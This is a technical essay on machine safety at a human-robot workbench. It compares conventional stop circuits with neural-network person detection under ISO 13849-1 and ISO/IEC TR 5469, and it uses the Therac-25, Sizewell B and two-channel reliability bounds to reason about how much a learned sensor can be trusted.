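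This check works only when the contactors are supposed to be open. If one welds during a long run, the fault stays hidden until the next stop, which then depends on the other contactor. Someone therefore has to operate the circuit periodically. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, gives an emergency stop example in which the company ensures that someone presses each button at least once a year. Another circuit in the handbook has a single contactor and a module that monitors it for welding. If the contactor fails to open, the module trips a circuit breaker further up the supply.

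American engineers call this property control reliability. The data sheet *E-Stop Safety Relay* quotes the ANSI B11.19 definition, under which no single failure may significantly affect how the machine stops. After a component failure, the circuit must either stop the machine or prevent its next cycle.

### Where the failure figures come from

Manufacturers have tested switches like these for decades, so engineers can estimate how often the whole chain will fail. For a part that wears out, the starting point is a figure called B10D, the number of operations by which 10% of such parts will have failed dangerously. The mean time to a dangerous failure, in years, is then

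MTTF_D = B10D / (0.1 × n)

where n is the number of operations per year. Hauke and colleagues work through a machine whose guard door opens once an hour, 16 hours a day, all year, which makes 5,840 operations. They take contactors with a B10 of 1,000,000 operations and assume that half of all failures are dangerous, which doubles the figure to a B10D of 2,000,000. The result is about 3,400 years. No contactor will last that long. The number expresses how rarely contactors fail during their working life, which the method takes to be 20 years.

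Engineers use such figures to calculate an hourly failure rate for each part of the chain. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop calculation under ISO 13849-1, which breaks down as follows.

| Part of the chain | Equipment | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Button with two contacts | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller (2.00 × 10⁻⁹), input module (1.00 × 10⁻⁹), output module (2.00 × 10⁻⁹) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
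| Reaction | Two monitored contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

The limit for PL e is 10⁻⁷, almost fourteen times this total. A thousand such machines running day and night would have one dangerous failure of the emergency stop about every 15 years. Two-thirds of the total comes from the controller and its modules, the most complicated parts.

Hauke and colleagues calculate 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ for their own emergency stop, twelve times the Siemens figure, although the hardware is similar. They assume that self-tests catch 90% of dangerous faults in the button and contactors, while Siemens assumes at least 99%. They also place the circuit in structural category 3, where engineers may credit a channel with at most 100 years between dangerous failures, however good its parts are. Siemens uses category 4, where the cap is 2,500 years. Both circuits still qualify for PL e, but the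 calculation depends on assumptions about testing and structure as well as on data about parts.

Engineers have no comparable measure for the network at the bench. It doesn't wear out, so it has no B10D. Whether it misses somebody depends on what is in front of the cameras, so the number of times it has operated does little to predict a miss.

### Testing and updating

The conventional chain is also much easier to test. Suppose the safety relay has six inputs that are either on or off: two from the stop button, two from the scanner, one from the reset button and one from the mirror contacts. A technician could try all 2⁶ = 64 combinations in an afternoon. The order of the signals also matters because of the monitored start, but that adds a manageable number of cases. A small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has far too many possible versions to test, since their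 number is about 740,000 digits long.

A safety controller is harder to test exhaustively than the relay it replaces, because someone has to program it. Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary software and two or three in well-written software. The Space Shuttle's software had fewer than one per 10,000 lines. At the rate for well-written software, a 200-line stop program would have a roughly even chance of containing an error. It is therefore valuable to keep the program short and have someone else check it.

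Keeping the network outside the safety function also makes it easier to update. The company running the bench will want to retrain it when workers start wearing winter jackets or a new product goes into assembly. If the network is a safety function, each new version needs fresh evidence that it still detects people well enough. If it is outside the safety function, the company can install the new version without repeating the safety calculation or recertifying the stop chain.

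That holds only if the update leaves the assumptions behind the calculation intact, including how often the arm stops. At one stop an hour, the contactors in the door example would reach their 2,000,000 operations after 342 years. If a new version of the network sent the arm towards the worker so often that the contactors opened 30 times an hour, they would reach that figure in about 11 years, and the company would have to replace them well before the end of the 20-year working life. Someone should therefore compare the number of stops before and after each update, even though the network has no connection to the stop circuit.

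### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing hardware interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses of radiation. Some patients died and others were seriously injured.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped develop an earlier model, the Therac-20, from a machine that could work without a computer. The Therac-20 kept that machine's protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, and its computer only made it more convenient to use. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied more on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis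 gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, but did not justify it.

The two models later allowed a nearly controlled comparison, because the Therac-20 turned out to contain the same software error that had contributed to patient deaths in Tyler, Texas. Its interlocks limited the consequences, and Leveson and Turner report no injuries from the error.

Long use had not exposed the errors. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant hours of use. Edward Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pointed out that the overdoses happened only when an operator did something within a very narrow window of time. Testing can easily miss such errors. In January 1987, while AECL and the FDA were still discussing how to correct the machine after the Tyler accidents, a different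 software error caused a patient's overdose in Yakima, Washington.

The FDA then concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. AECL added a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse. Miller wrote afterwards that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new hardware and software safety features would prevent another catastrophe. Engineers who want to keep learned perception outside the safety function reason the same way. They expect the network to contain undiscovered errors, and they want a stop that works despite them.

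Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They argue that hardware usually fails in fewer ways, so its failures are easier to protect against. But they also call it nearly useless to blame the Therac-25 accidents on software, because many other things went wrong. The instruments that measured the dose were conventional hardware, and they failed too, indicating a low dose because the intense beam had saturated them. The treatment rooms had emergency switches, but the operators had no reliable sign that anything was wrong. A worker at the bench who leans over the scanner's beam could be in a similar position, because the scanner is a conventional sensor that would be working perfectly but not measuring the right thing.

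The Therac-25 is an imperfect comparison for learned perception. A single programmer wrote its software by hand, with very little documentation, and nobody outside AECL checked it. A carefully developed neural network would have different weaknesses. Leveson and Turner also object only to giving software sole responsibility for safety, so an engineer could agree with them and still let a network perform part of a safety function, provided that no single error by the network could hurt anyone.

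Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a later article looking back over 30 years, that software often controls even the hardware backups that remain. The safety controller in the Siemens calculation is an example. The case for the conventional chain therefore rests less on avoiding software than on keeping it small and using it to check something unambiguous, such as whether a contact is open.

### The price in floor space and lost time

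The main objection to this view is that conventional sensors detect only whether something is in a fixed zone. A scanner reacts the same way to a worker reaching for the arm and to one walking past with a trolley. It has to stop the arm in both cases to be safe in the first, so the robot either stops often or needs a lot of empty floor around it.

The distances required by ISO 13855 can make the guarded area much larger than the area the arm can reach. Suppose the arm at the bench can reach 0.8 m in front of its base, sweeping a half-circle of about 1 m². The older formula puts the boundary 1.84 m further out, so the scanner has to guard a half-circle of nearly 11 m². Robots that take longer to stop need even more space. The humanoid cell at Siemens measures 3 m by 1.5 m, so its shorter side is less than the 1.76 m that a person could walk during the worst-case stop.

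Frequent stops can also make people less safe, because they give workers a reason to bypass the protection. Siemens notes that its coded safety switches for doors are harder to bypass than ordinary position switches, but they don't remove that reason.

Defenders of the conventional approach can reply that much of this loss is avoidable. Replacing the scanner with a light curtain would bring the boundary more than a metre closer to the arm. It could also raise the performance level (PL), since Siemens's examples reach PL e with a light curtain but only PL d with a laser scanner. Speed and separation monitoring, or power and force limiting, can replace some of the full stops.

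The network can do more than schedule tasks without becoming a safety function. Egawa and Mariani describe a "supervision" pattern in which a separate function limits the learned component to a safe set of actions, and the component chooses freely among them. At the bench, the network could choose the arm's path and speed while a conventional controller enforced the speed limit for each zone. A poor choice would then only slow the work, as long as the zones and limits were right.

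The strength of this reply depends on how long people stay near the robot. People visited the South Korean cell once every 12 to 15 minutes. If each visit had stopped the robot for a full minute, the cell would have lost 7% to 8% of its working time. Many companies would accept that loss in return for a stop chain whose failure rate they can calculate, and better scheduling might recover part of it.

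The worker stays at the bench, fitting covers within the arm's reach, so a scanner with its boundary at the required distance would keep the arm still for almost the entire shift. A light curtain between them would stop the arm every time the worker reached for a motor. Power and force limiting, the remaining conventional option, would make every screw take longer. Working quickly at such close range would require a sensor that can distinguish a hand picking up a cover from a hand moving under the screwdriver, which a scanner or light curtain doesn't do.

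## The case for letting learned perception carry part of the safety function

Other engineers would give the network part of the safety function, under restricted conditions. Their concern is the sensor, not the relays and contactors. If the sensor can't recognise a danger, people get hurt however reliable the circuit behind it is, and the circuit's calculated failure rate doesn't account for those injuries.

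*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls ordinary sensors "semantically blind" because they can't tell an authorised operator from an intruder, or normal work from a dangerous movement. It argues that this leads to needless stops or hidden risks. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich, says conventional measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. The original edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), makes the more guarded case that AI is relevant to safety functions because it might provide new ways to reduce risk.

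### Which hazards need a learned sensor

Supporters point to three limits of the scanner, each of which needs a different remedy: it can't detect a hand above its beam, it can't detect a person hidden behind a pallet, and it can't distinguish a box from a person.

Any sensor that measures a whole volume can detect the hand without classifying it as a hand. The Norwegian sensor maker Sonair makes this argument for its own product in a press release, published by Motion and Mechatronics as *Robot Safety is Now 3D* (2026). Sonair criticises laser scanners because they scan a single plane and miss people above or below it.

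Seeing the person behind the pallet requires a better viewpoint. NVIDIA, the chip maker, proposes mounting cameras around the workplace to supplement the robot's own sensors. In its design for a forklift that loads trailers, the cameras monitor the trailer's interior and raise an alert when something blocks their view.

Only telling a box from a person clearly requires interpretation, since both reflect light and sound. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype camera system that uses AI to tell people from other objects. But a sensor that stops the arm for both is already safe, so the distinction seems at first to save only time.

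Learned perception can also prevent injuries where goods have to pass through the protective field. Engineers commonly "mute" a light curtain while a pallet goes through so that the pallet doesn't stop the machine. Somebody who slips in beside the pallet may then go undetected. If 5,000 pallets a year enter a cell and a person walks in beside one in every 2,000, there would be 2.5 undetected entries a year. A network that detected 95% of those people would reduce this to one undetected entry every eight years. Over 2,000 working hours a year, a curtain at the worst failure rate that PL d allows would have one dangerous fault in 500 years, so a more reliable curtain would hardly help.

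Engineers who prefer to keep the network outside the safety function can accept this example, because a network that only adds stops would prevent the same injuries even without a safety grade. Supporters of a graded network answer that a company has less reason to test and maintain a component that its safety case doesn't rely on. The integrator also can't use an ungraded network to justify a smaller protective field or a faster arm.

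### How TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024. According to Egawa and Mariani, it was written in liaison with the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508. As a technical report, it provides non-binding guidance. It filled a gap, since mature functional safety standards didn't cover AI and some explicitly forbade it. According to BSI's summary, an earlier ISO report on machine learning in machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5, excludes safety-related sensors that use AI.

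TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: performing a safety function, controlling equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and helping engineers design safety functions. It classifies each application by usage level, which depends on what the AI can affect.

| Usage level | What the AI does | Example at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automated decisions inside the safety system | The network triggers the protective stop |
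| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making such decisions | A learned diagnostic looks for dirt on the scanner |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions | A language model helps engineers draft the stopping rule |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The network only adds stops |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | The network counts finished motors |

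Huang and colleagues show why the B levels matter. They had a large language model extract a stopping rule from ISO 13849-1 for engineers to verify. Ordinary software applies the rule while the robot runs, and lets the robot move only if

d ≥ v_max·T_stop + 1.5·d_brake

Here d is the distance to the person, v_max the highest speed at which person and robot can approach each other, T_stop the time from camera exposure to stop signal, and d_brake the robot's braking distance. At the bench, with a closing speed of 2.1 m/s, a signal delay of 0.1 s and a braking distance of 75 mm, the rule requires about 0.32 m. ISO 13855 requires 0.77 m even before any allowance for reaching. The rule requires less because it doesn't explicitly include the 0.48 m that a person walks while the arm brakes, and its extra margin on the braking distance covers only about 0.04 m of that. Conventional hardware would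 execute such a rule correctly and still stop the robot too late, and a second channel using the same rule would repeat the mistake.

TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely with existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs further methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain several classes. For example, the software libraries that do a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

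At levels A to C, TR 5469 offers a route for Class I and Class II, but not for Class III. It also limits AI at these levels to learning during development, so the bench's network couldn't keep training while it guarded the worker. At level D, any class is acceptable and the AI may continue learning. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) takes the level D route, using AI to inform operators how leaked gas may spread, while an independent emergency shutdown uses conventional logic.

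### From training images to acceptance criteria

For AI technology that existing standards don't fully cover, TR 5469 uses a "three-stage realisation principle". The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from data and human expertise (which includes training), and processing new inputs to generate outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they need, break each property into specific questions, find methods of answering them and set acceptance criteria. They then have to show, in an overall argument, that meeting the criteria makes the risk tolerable.

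The report applies this to a mobile robot in a warehouse. Cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to everything in the image. Conventional software turns the estimates into a 3D view, checks it for a safety violation and triggers the protective stop if it finds one. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the network is level A1 and Class II, while the rest of the chain can follow existing standards.

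One property in that example is specifiability, or how precisely engineers can state what the network must do. At the bench, they would have to decide how much of a kneeling worker must be visible before a missed detection counts as an error. They would also need a labelling policy. For a car that detects pedestrians, TR 5469 suggests having two people label each image independently and a third person label a random tenth of the images. Another property is verifiability, which includes defining a correct output and deciding in advance when testing may end.

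For medium-level requirements, an annex suggests that the data should in principle include every pair of values of the most relevant risk factors. Suppose the engineers list posture, clothing, lighting, position and obstruction, with four values each. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones include every pair. Those 16 would include a kneeling worker in a dark jacket, and a dark jacket in low sun, but might not include all three conditions together. Stricter requirements can call for every combination of three values.

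### The three architectures at the bench

TR 5469 favors designing a system to tolerate the AI's failures over relying only on improving the AI. It describes three architectures that engineers can use separately or together.

In the back-up architecture, a monitor watches the network and hands control to a simpler, non-AI function when it detects a problem. At the bench, the monitor might compare each image with the training data and signal the safety relay to stop the arm if the lighting is unfamiliar. This architecture needs a conventional stop as its back-up action, and the monitor must react while there is still time to brake. However, classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. If the network confidently labels a kneeling worker as a trolley, the monitor may detect nothing wrong and let the arm keep moving.

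In the supervision architecture, the network chooses the arm's path and speed while a conventional controller caps the speed in each zone. The controller could also keep the screwdriver out of the space where the worker picks up covers, and it would need a conventional stop in case the arm exceeded either limit. But tight limits remove most of the benefit, because a speed cap low enough to make any contact harmless means the arm works no faster than it would with power and force limiting. With a higher cap, the worker's safety depends partly on the network.

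The redundancy architecture combines the outputs of several learned models, for instance by voting. Egawa and Mariani present it as the option for cases where engineers know of no back-up or safe limits. At the bench, the arm could stop when at least two of three networks detect a person. If each network missed one approach in a thousand, and the misses were independent, the vote would miss about three in a million. That independence is doubtful, since one trolley can hide the worker from all three networks. The architecture needs no conventional sensor, but it still needs conventional parts to stop the motors.

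Huang and colleagues built a related system in which two small computers run perception and control in parallel. If one computer fails, the other keeps protecting people while the first recovers. They describe the design as a path towards PL d, but it is not certified at that level. The second computer protects against a hardware fault, but if both run the same network on similar images, they will tend to fail to detect the same people.

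### What the certificates cover

Several companies advertise safety-rated 3D sensors or "safe AI" cameras, and the grade doesn't always apply to the ability to recognise people.

The best-documented recent example is Sonair's ADAR One, a 3D ultrasonic sensor that the certification company exida assessed in June 2026. The company's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) covers the whole function of detecting people, body parts or hazardous objects in a protective zone and bringing the machine to a safe state. It rates the sensor PL d and SIL 2 capable, with 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

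The certified function uses no learned recognition. Sonair's *ADAR One user manual* explains that the sensor emits ultrasonic pulses and receives the echoes with an array of small receivers. It calculates distance from an echo's travel time and direction from the slight differences in when the echo reaches each receiver, then checks whether any of the resulting 3D points lie inside the protective zone. The sensor also sends its point cloud over Ethernet, where a neural network could use it, but the manual classifies that connection as non-safe. Its warning-zone outputs have no performance level either.

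The manual limits even the certified function in ways that affect its use at the bench. Sonair verified the detection of people with cylinders wrapped in two layers of corduroy, 70 mm thick for a leg and 155 mm for a torso. An adult's wrist is usually thinner than 70 mm, so these tests don't establish that the sensor would detect a hand alone. Fur and other sound-absorbing clothing can also reduce detection. The safety properties that define the limits of use include a demand rate of four per hour, and the South Korean cell had four or five visits an hour.

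SICK's safeVisionary2 camera measures distance from the travel time of light and monitors a 3D protective field. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports that it is certified to PL c. This is one level below the ISO 10218-2 default for a protective stop, so an integrator would have to justify using the camera for that function. SICK sells its learned person detection as a separate product, the Visionary AI-Assist. Controls, Drives & Automation's *AI people and object detection* describes it as a product for warning and assisting, although users can also program it to send stop commands.

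The strongest commercial claim for a learned safety sensor comes from the Czech company Invanta. Its *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces SIL 1 certification under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, for an AI camera sensor that stops a machine when it detects a person in a critical zone. The announcement alone doesn't establish that the certificate covers the network's ability to recognise people, because an assessor could grade the electronics and the stop output while treating the detection rate as a stated performance limit. A buyer would need the certificate and safety manual to find out. SIL 1 is also one grade below the default for a protective stop.

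Other claims are weaker than they sound. LUIS Technology's *The world's first safe AI camera* advertises a vehicle camera whose AI warns the driver about people, but it describes only the environment in which the camera communicates with the vehicle as functionally safe. NVIDIA says that the testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected its forklift design, but inspecting a concept does not certify a product.

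Test methods for learned detectors are starting to appear. DGUV (2026), the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, has had a test principle in force since February for visual systems that distinguish people from objects by shape. It refers to existing rules for assistance systems on machines and commercial vehicles. Researchers who favour learned detection accept that it isn't ready. Fraunhofer IKS says in a white paper that technical and legislative challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments.

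### Does good process show that the network works?

Critics of TR 5469 argue that a team can follow it and document careful work without limiting how often the network misses people. The team could label every image twice, cover every pair of risk factors and meet its own stopping criteria, and still have a network that misses one approach in a thousand. With four approaches an hour, that would be 0.004 misses an hour, or 4,000 times the failure rate that PL d allows. To meet the PL d limit, the network could miss at most one approach in four million. TR 5469 doesn't provide a way to convert evidence about a network into a safety grade. The certification company Nemko lists the lack of quantitative SIL mappings among the report's limitations.

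Supporters can reply that conventional safety software also relies on evidence about process. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that functional safety standards link each SIL to measures that developers should apply, and that different combinations of measures can achieve the same SIL. exida's certificate uses this approach for design errors, stating that Sonair met the design-process requirements for SIL 2 and PL d, which are intended to control such errors. The certified failure rate counts faults inside the sensor, so it wouldn't include a person whom the sensor missed because of a fur coat. Comparing a network's misses with that rate therefore holds the network to a stricter standard than the ultrasonic sensor.

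In addition to process measures, TR 5469 recommends basing the size of the test set on the target failure rate and the required statistical confidence, and including more of the rare events that could do the most harm. Once the system is in use, its incident record provides further evidence.

Conventional certificates do not measure every dangerous miss. But engineers have long experience of which measures prevent mistakes in ordinary software, and much less with trained networks. Physical tests also support conclusions beyond the cases tested. An ultrasonic sensor receives a stronger echo from a thick cylinder than from a thin one of the same material, so if it reliably detects a 70 mm cylinder wrapped in corduroy, engineers have a physical reason to expect it to detect a thicker leg in the same trousers at the same distance.

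A neural network has no comparable worst case to test. Small, seemingly random changes to an image can change the network's output, so a network that detects a kneeling worker may miss a larger, closer one. TR 5469 acknowledges that testing can't set a hard upper limit on the error rate. Testing can give a statistical confidence interval for the highest error rate, but the interval holds only while the workplace sufficiently resembles the test data.

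## The case for counting a complex channel and a simple one together

Testing can support only a modest claim about the network. A third group of engineers accepts this and pairs the network with a stop channel so simple that it may contain no design mistakes. They argue that the pair supports a much stronger claim than either channel does alone.

At the bench, channel A would be the cameras and the network, which can recognise a kneeling worker but sometimes miss one. Channel B would be the scanner and the safety relay, which react only when something crosses a boundary. Either channel can stop the arm, so the worker is in danger only when both fail. Engineers who keep the network outside the safety function might install the same equipment, but they would give the network no credit when calculating the risk.

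Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, take a similar position on AI in general. They would treat every learned component as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its behaviour while the system runs. In their view, trying to make the AI itself trustworthy is intrinsically difficult and usually gives little credible assurance.

### The two protection systems at Sizewell B

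The numerical argument comes from nuclear engineering. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can shut down its reactor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that the primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of mistakes, so the primary system was required to have a probability of failure on demand (failure when the reactor needs to shut down) of no more than one in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software.

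If two systems each failed once in 1,000 demands and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. But a demand that is difficult for one system is often difficult for the other, even when separate teams built them, so their failures tend to coincide. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reports a British study group's conclusion that claims of extremely high reliability are "not believable" if they assume complete independence between two software systems.

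A co-author of the 2012 paper had faced this problem in the early 1990s, when assessors were working on Sizewell B. The paper's solution is to estimate how likely the simple system is to contain any design fault that could make it fail, instead of how often it fails. The pairing was still in use in a later reactor design, the UK HPR1000. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, concluded in its assessment of that design that a hardware-based secondary protection system made the layers of defence different enough from each other.

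### Why the two probabilities multiply

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if no design fault will ever make it fail on a demand. The definition covers only failures that matter for safety, so a perfect stop channel could still show the wrong message on its display. They call a channel "possibly perfect" because the claim that it is perfect might be wrong.

Let pA be the probability that the network fails on a randomly chosen approach by a worker, and pB the probability that the scanner channel is imperfect. There are four combinations, since the network either fails or doesn't and the scanner channel is either perfect or imperfect.

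| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A detects the worker | The arm stops | The arm stops |
| A misses the worker | The arm stops | The arm may keep moving |

Only the bottom right combination can hurt anyone. Littlewood and Rushby then make a pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect B fails every time A fails. This gives

P(both channels fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

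The last step requires "A fails" and "B is imperfect" to be independent, and in this case they are. The scanner channel either has a design fault or doesn't, and this stays the same each time a worker approaches. An assessor who knew which was true would therefore be no better able to predict whether the network will miss the next worker.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, explain this with two urns. One urn contains a ball for every possible demand, and the ball is black if A fails on that demand. The other contains a ball for every program that the developers of B might have written, and the ball is black if the program is flawed. The developers draw one ball from the second urn when they build B, and each new demand is a draw from the first. The colour of one ball does not affect the colour of the other.

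The same multiplication would be wrong if pB were a failure rate. Suppose the network misses one approach in 100 and the scanner channel misses one in 1,000. If the scanner's misses all happen when the network is also failing, both channels fail together once in 1,000 approaches, and the network adds no protection beyond the scanner's. Multiplying the rates would give one in 100,000, which is a hundred times too low.

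Suppose instead that the scanner channel has one chance in 1,000 of containing a design fault, so that on average one of every 1,000 separately designed versions is faulty. With the other 999, the arm always stops, however poor the network is. With the faulty version, the pair fails at worst as often as the network does, once in 100 approaches. The average failure rate over all the versions is therefore at most one in 100,000. This limit holds whichever approaches defeat the faulty version, because the calculation already assumes that it fails whenever the network does.

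The average of one failure in 100,000 approaches can mislead a company that buys the equipment, because no bench in this example fails at that rate. The company almost certainly gets a design that never fails for this reason, but it has a small chance of getting one that fails a thousand times as often as the average. If it installs the same design on 1,000 robots, either all of them have the fault or none do.

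### When one mistake defeats both channels

The derivation treats pA and pB as known. In practice assessors have to estimate them, and one estimate can affect the other. Someone who sees the network fail in testing may start to wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and then trust the scanner channel less as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability, C, that a common cause, such as a shared component or a misunderstood requirement, has defeated both channels. The bound becomes

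P(both channels fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

When C is small, C + pA·pB is close enough and slightly more cautious.

Suppose pA is 0.01, pB is 0.001 and C is 0.00001. The product of pA and pB is 0.00001, and adding C gives a total of 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 approaches. If C is 0.001, the total rises to about 0.00101, or roughly one in 1,000. The table also includes a network that misses people a tenth as often.

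| | C = 0.00001 | C = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Network misses one approach in 100 | 0.00002 | 0.00101 |
| Network misses one approach in 1,000 | 0.000011 | 0.001001 |

With the higher value of C, making the network ten times better reduces the total by less than 1%. A team in that position would gain more from looking for shared mistakes than from collecting more training images.

Littlewood and Rushby's example uses 0.001 for pA, 0.01 for pB and 0.00001 for C, and also comes to about 0.00002. They think the true probability of a common cause could be as low as one in ten million, but they choose a value a hundred times higher so that C also covers any remaining link between the assessor's two estimates. British assessors often refuse to accept that any system fails less than about once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, on the grounds that some doubt about the basic requirements always remains.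 Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, report that the failure rates assigned to common causes, rather than random failures, limited the reliability claimed for the two systems.

A robot's protection faces far more demands than a reactor's. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a reactor's protection system has to act about twice a year, while people approached the South Korean cell about four times an hour. Littlewood and Rushby convert their bound to a failure rate by multiplying it by the number of demands. At four approaches an hour, a bound of 0.00002 gives one failure every 12,500 hours, but PL d allows only one per million hours. The comparison is rough, because the failure rates calculated for a performance level mostly cover failing parts. Even so, C alone would have to fall to about 0.00000025 before the total could meet the PL d figure.

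However, C is very pessimistic because it assumes that a common fault defeats both channels on every demand. Somebody at a busy bench would notice such a fault on the first day, though it might stay hidden for months at a reactor. Frequent use therefore exposes the crudest shared faults, leaving those that appear only in unusual situations.

### Hardware, gaps in coverage and people

Littlewood and Rushby leave out random hardware failures for simplicity, since they expect these to be small compared with design faults. At the bench the integrator has to put them back. If the scanner channel has an undetected hardware fault for a fraction h of the time, and such faults have nothing to do with the network's misses, the total becomes roughly

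C + pA × (pB + h)

A stop circuit that only just meets PL d, with faults that stay hidden until a yearly test, is out of order about 0.4% of the time on average. With pA at 0.01, this adds 0.00004, which is twice the original total. A scanner is normally used so often that a fault would show up quickly. But if the network detects people further away and stops the arm first, nobody learns whether the scanner would have stopped it. The company could avoid this by recording the scanner's output on every approach, including those where the arm has already stopped.

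The argument also requires B to cover the same hazards as A. Sizewell B's secondary system was never meant to do this. The energy minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against "the less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). That division is reasonable for a reactor, because the faults that only one system covers are the rarest. But the scanner's gaps at the bench are not limited to rare events. If a worker leans over the beam in one approach in 100, only the network protects the worker in those cases. Even if the network misses leaning workers no more often than others, this adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, five times the original total.

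For the same reason, the calculation can't justify shrinking the scanner's field to save floor space. Counting the channels together supports a stronger safety claim, but it does little for a worker who spends the whole shift within the arm's reach.

Perfection doesn't apply to sensing either. A channel acts on a signal that stands in for the real event, and Littlewood and Rushby point out that how well the signal matches the event varies from one demand to another. Assessors therefore have to give sensing a reliability rather than a probability of perfection. The scanner, for example, detects something at shin height inside the boundary, which stands in for a person in danger. An assessor could plausibly call the chain from the scanner's output to the contactors perfect, but would have to measure separately how well the scanner detects people and check whether it tends to miss the same people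 as the network.

This problem is more serious with an emergency stop button. The circuit behind the button may well be free of design faults, but the channel includes the person who has to press it, and HSE would assume that they fail one time in ten. A trolley that hides the kneeling worker from the cameras may also hide the worker from a colleague at the next bench. An assessor therefore can't multiply 0.01 by 0.1 and claim one failure in 1,000 without evidence that the two failures are independent.

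Finally, someone has to estimate pB. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for thoroughly verified software, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. If testing reveals even one failure, the developers can no longer claim the channel is perfect and have to replace it. The estimate must also cover mistakes in the specification. For example, a heavier tool can make the scanner's boundary wrong, so the integrator would have to reconsider pB whenever the tool changed.

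### A simple monitor that overrules a complex controller

At Sizewell B, either system can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby describe another arrangement, a monitored architecture, in which a complex channel runs the machine by itself and a simple monitor steps in if it breaks a safety rule. The supervision architecture in TR 5469 works much the same way. At the bench, the monitor could be a small conventional program that keeps the arm out of the space where the worker picks up covers.

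The corresponding bound uses rates, because the controller is always at work and doesn't wait for a demand:

dangerous failures per hour ≤ M + F × pB

F is how often the controller does something unsafe, pB is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor. If the controller makes a dangerous move once every 1,000 hours and pB is 0.001, multiplying F by pB gives one failure per million hours, and M must be added to that.

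Aircraft guidelines already suggest that designers can reach Level A, the highest level of assurance, by combining a Level C operating channel with a Level A monitor. The benefit is that only the monitor, and not the operating channel, has to meet Level A.

The best-known version in computing is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation from Sha's department, describes it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety (2025)* lists three components: a high-performance controller that doesn't have to be trusted, a simple safe controller that might do nothing but halt the machine, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical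 systems, and the 2025 paper applies it to deep learning.

The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still succeed. Engineers use the term "region of attraction" for the states from which that controller can recover. The arm at the bench travels 125 mm between a stop signal and standstill at 500 mm/s, so the monitor must trigger the stop at least 125 mm before the worker's space. At 250 mm/s, with the same reaction time and braking, the arm needs only about 44 mm. A monitor that always used the 125 mm limit would interrupt movements at this lower speed about 81 mm too early.

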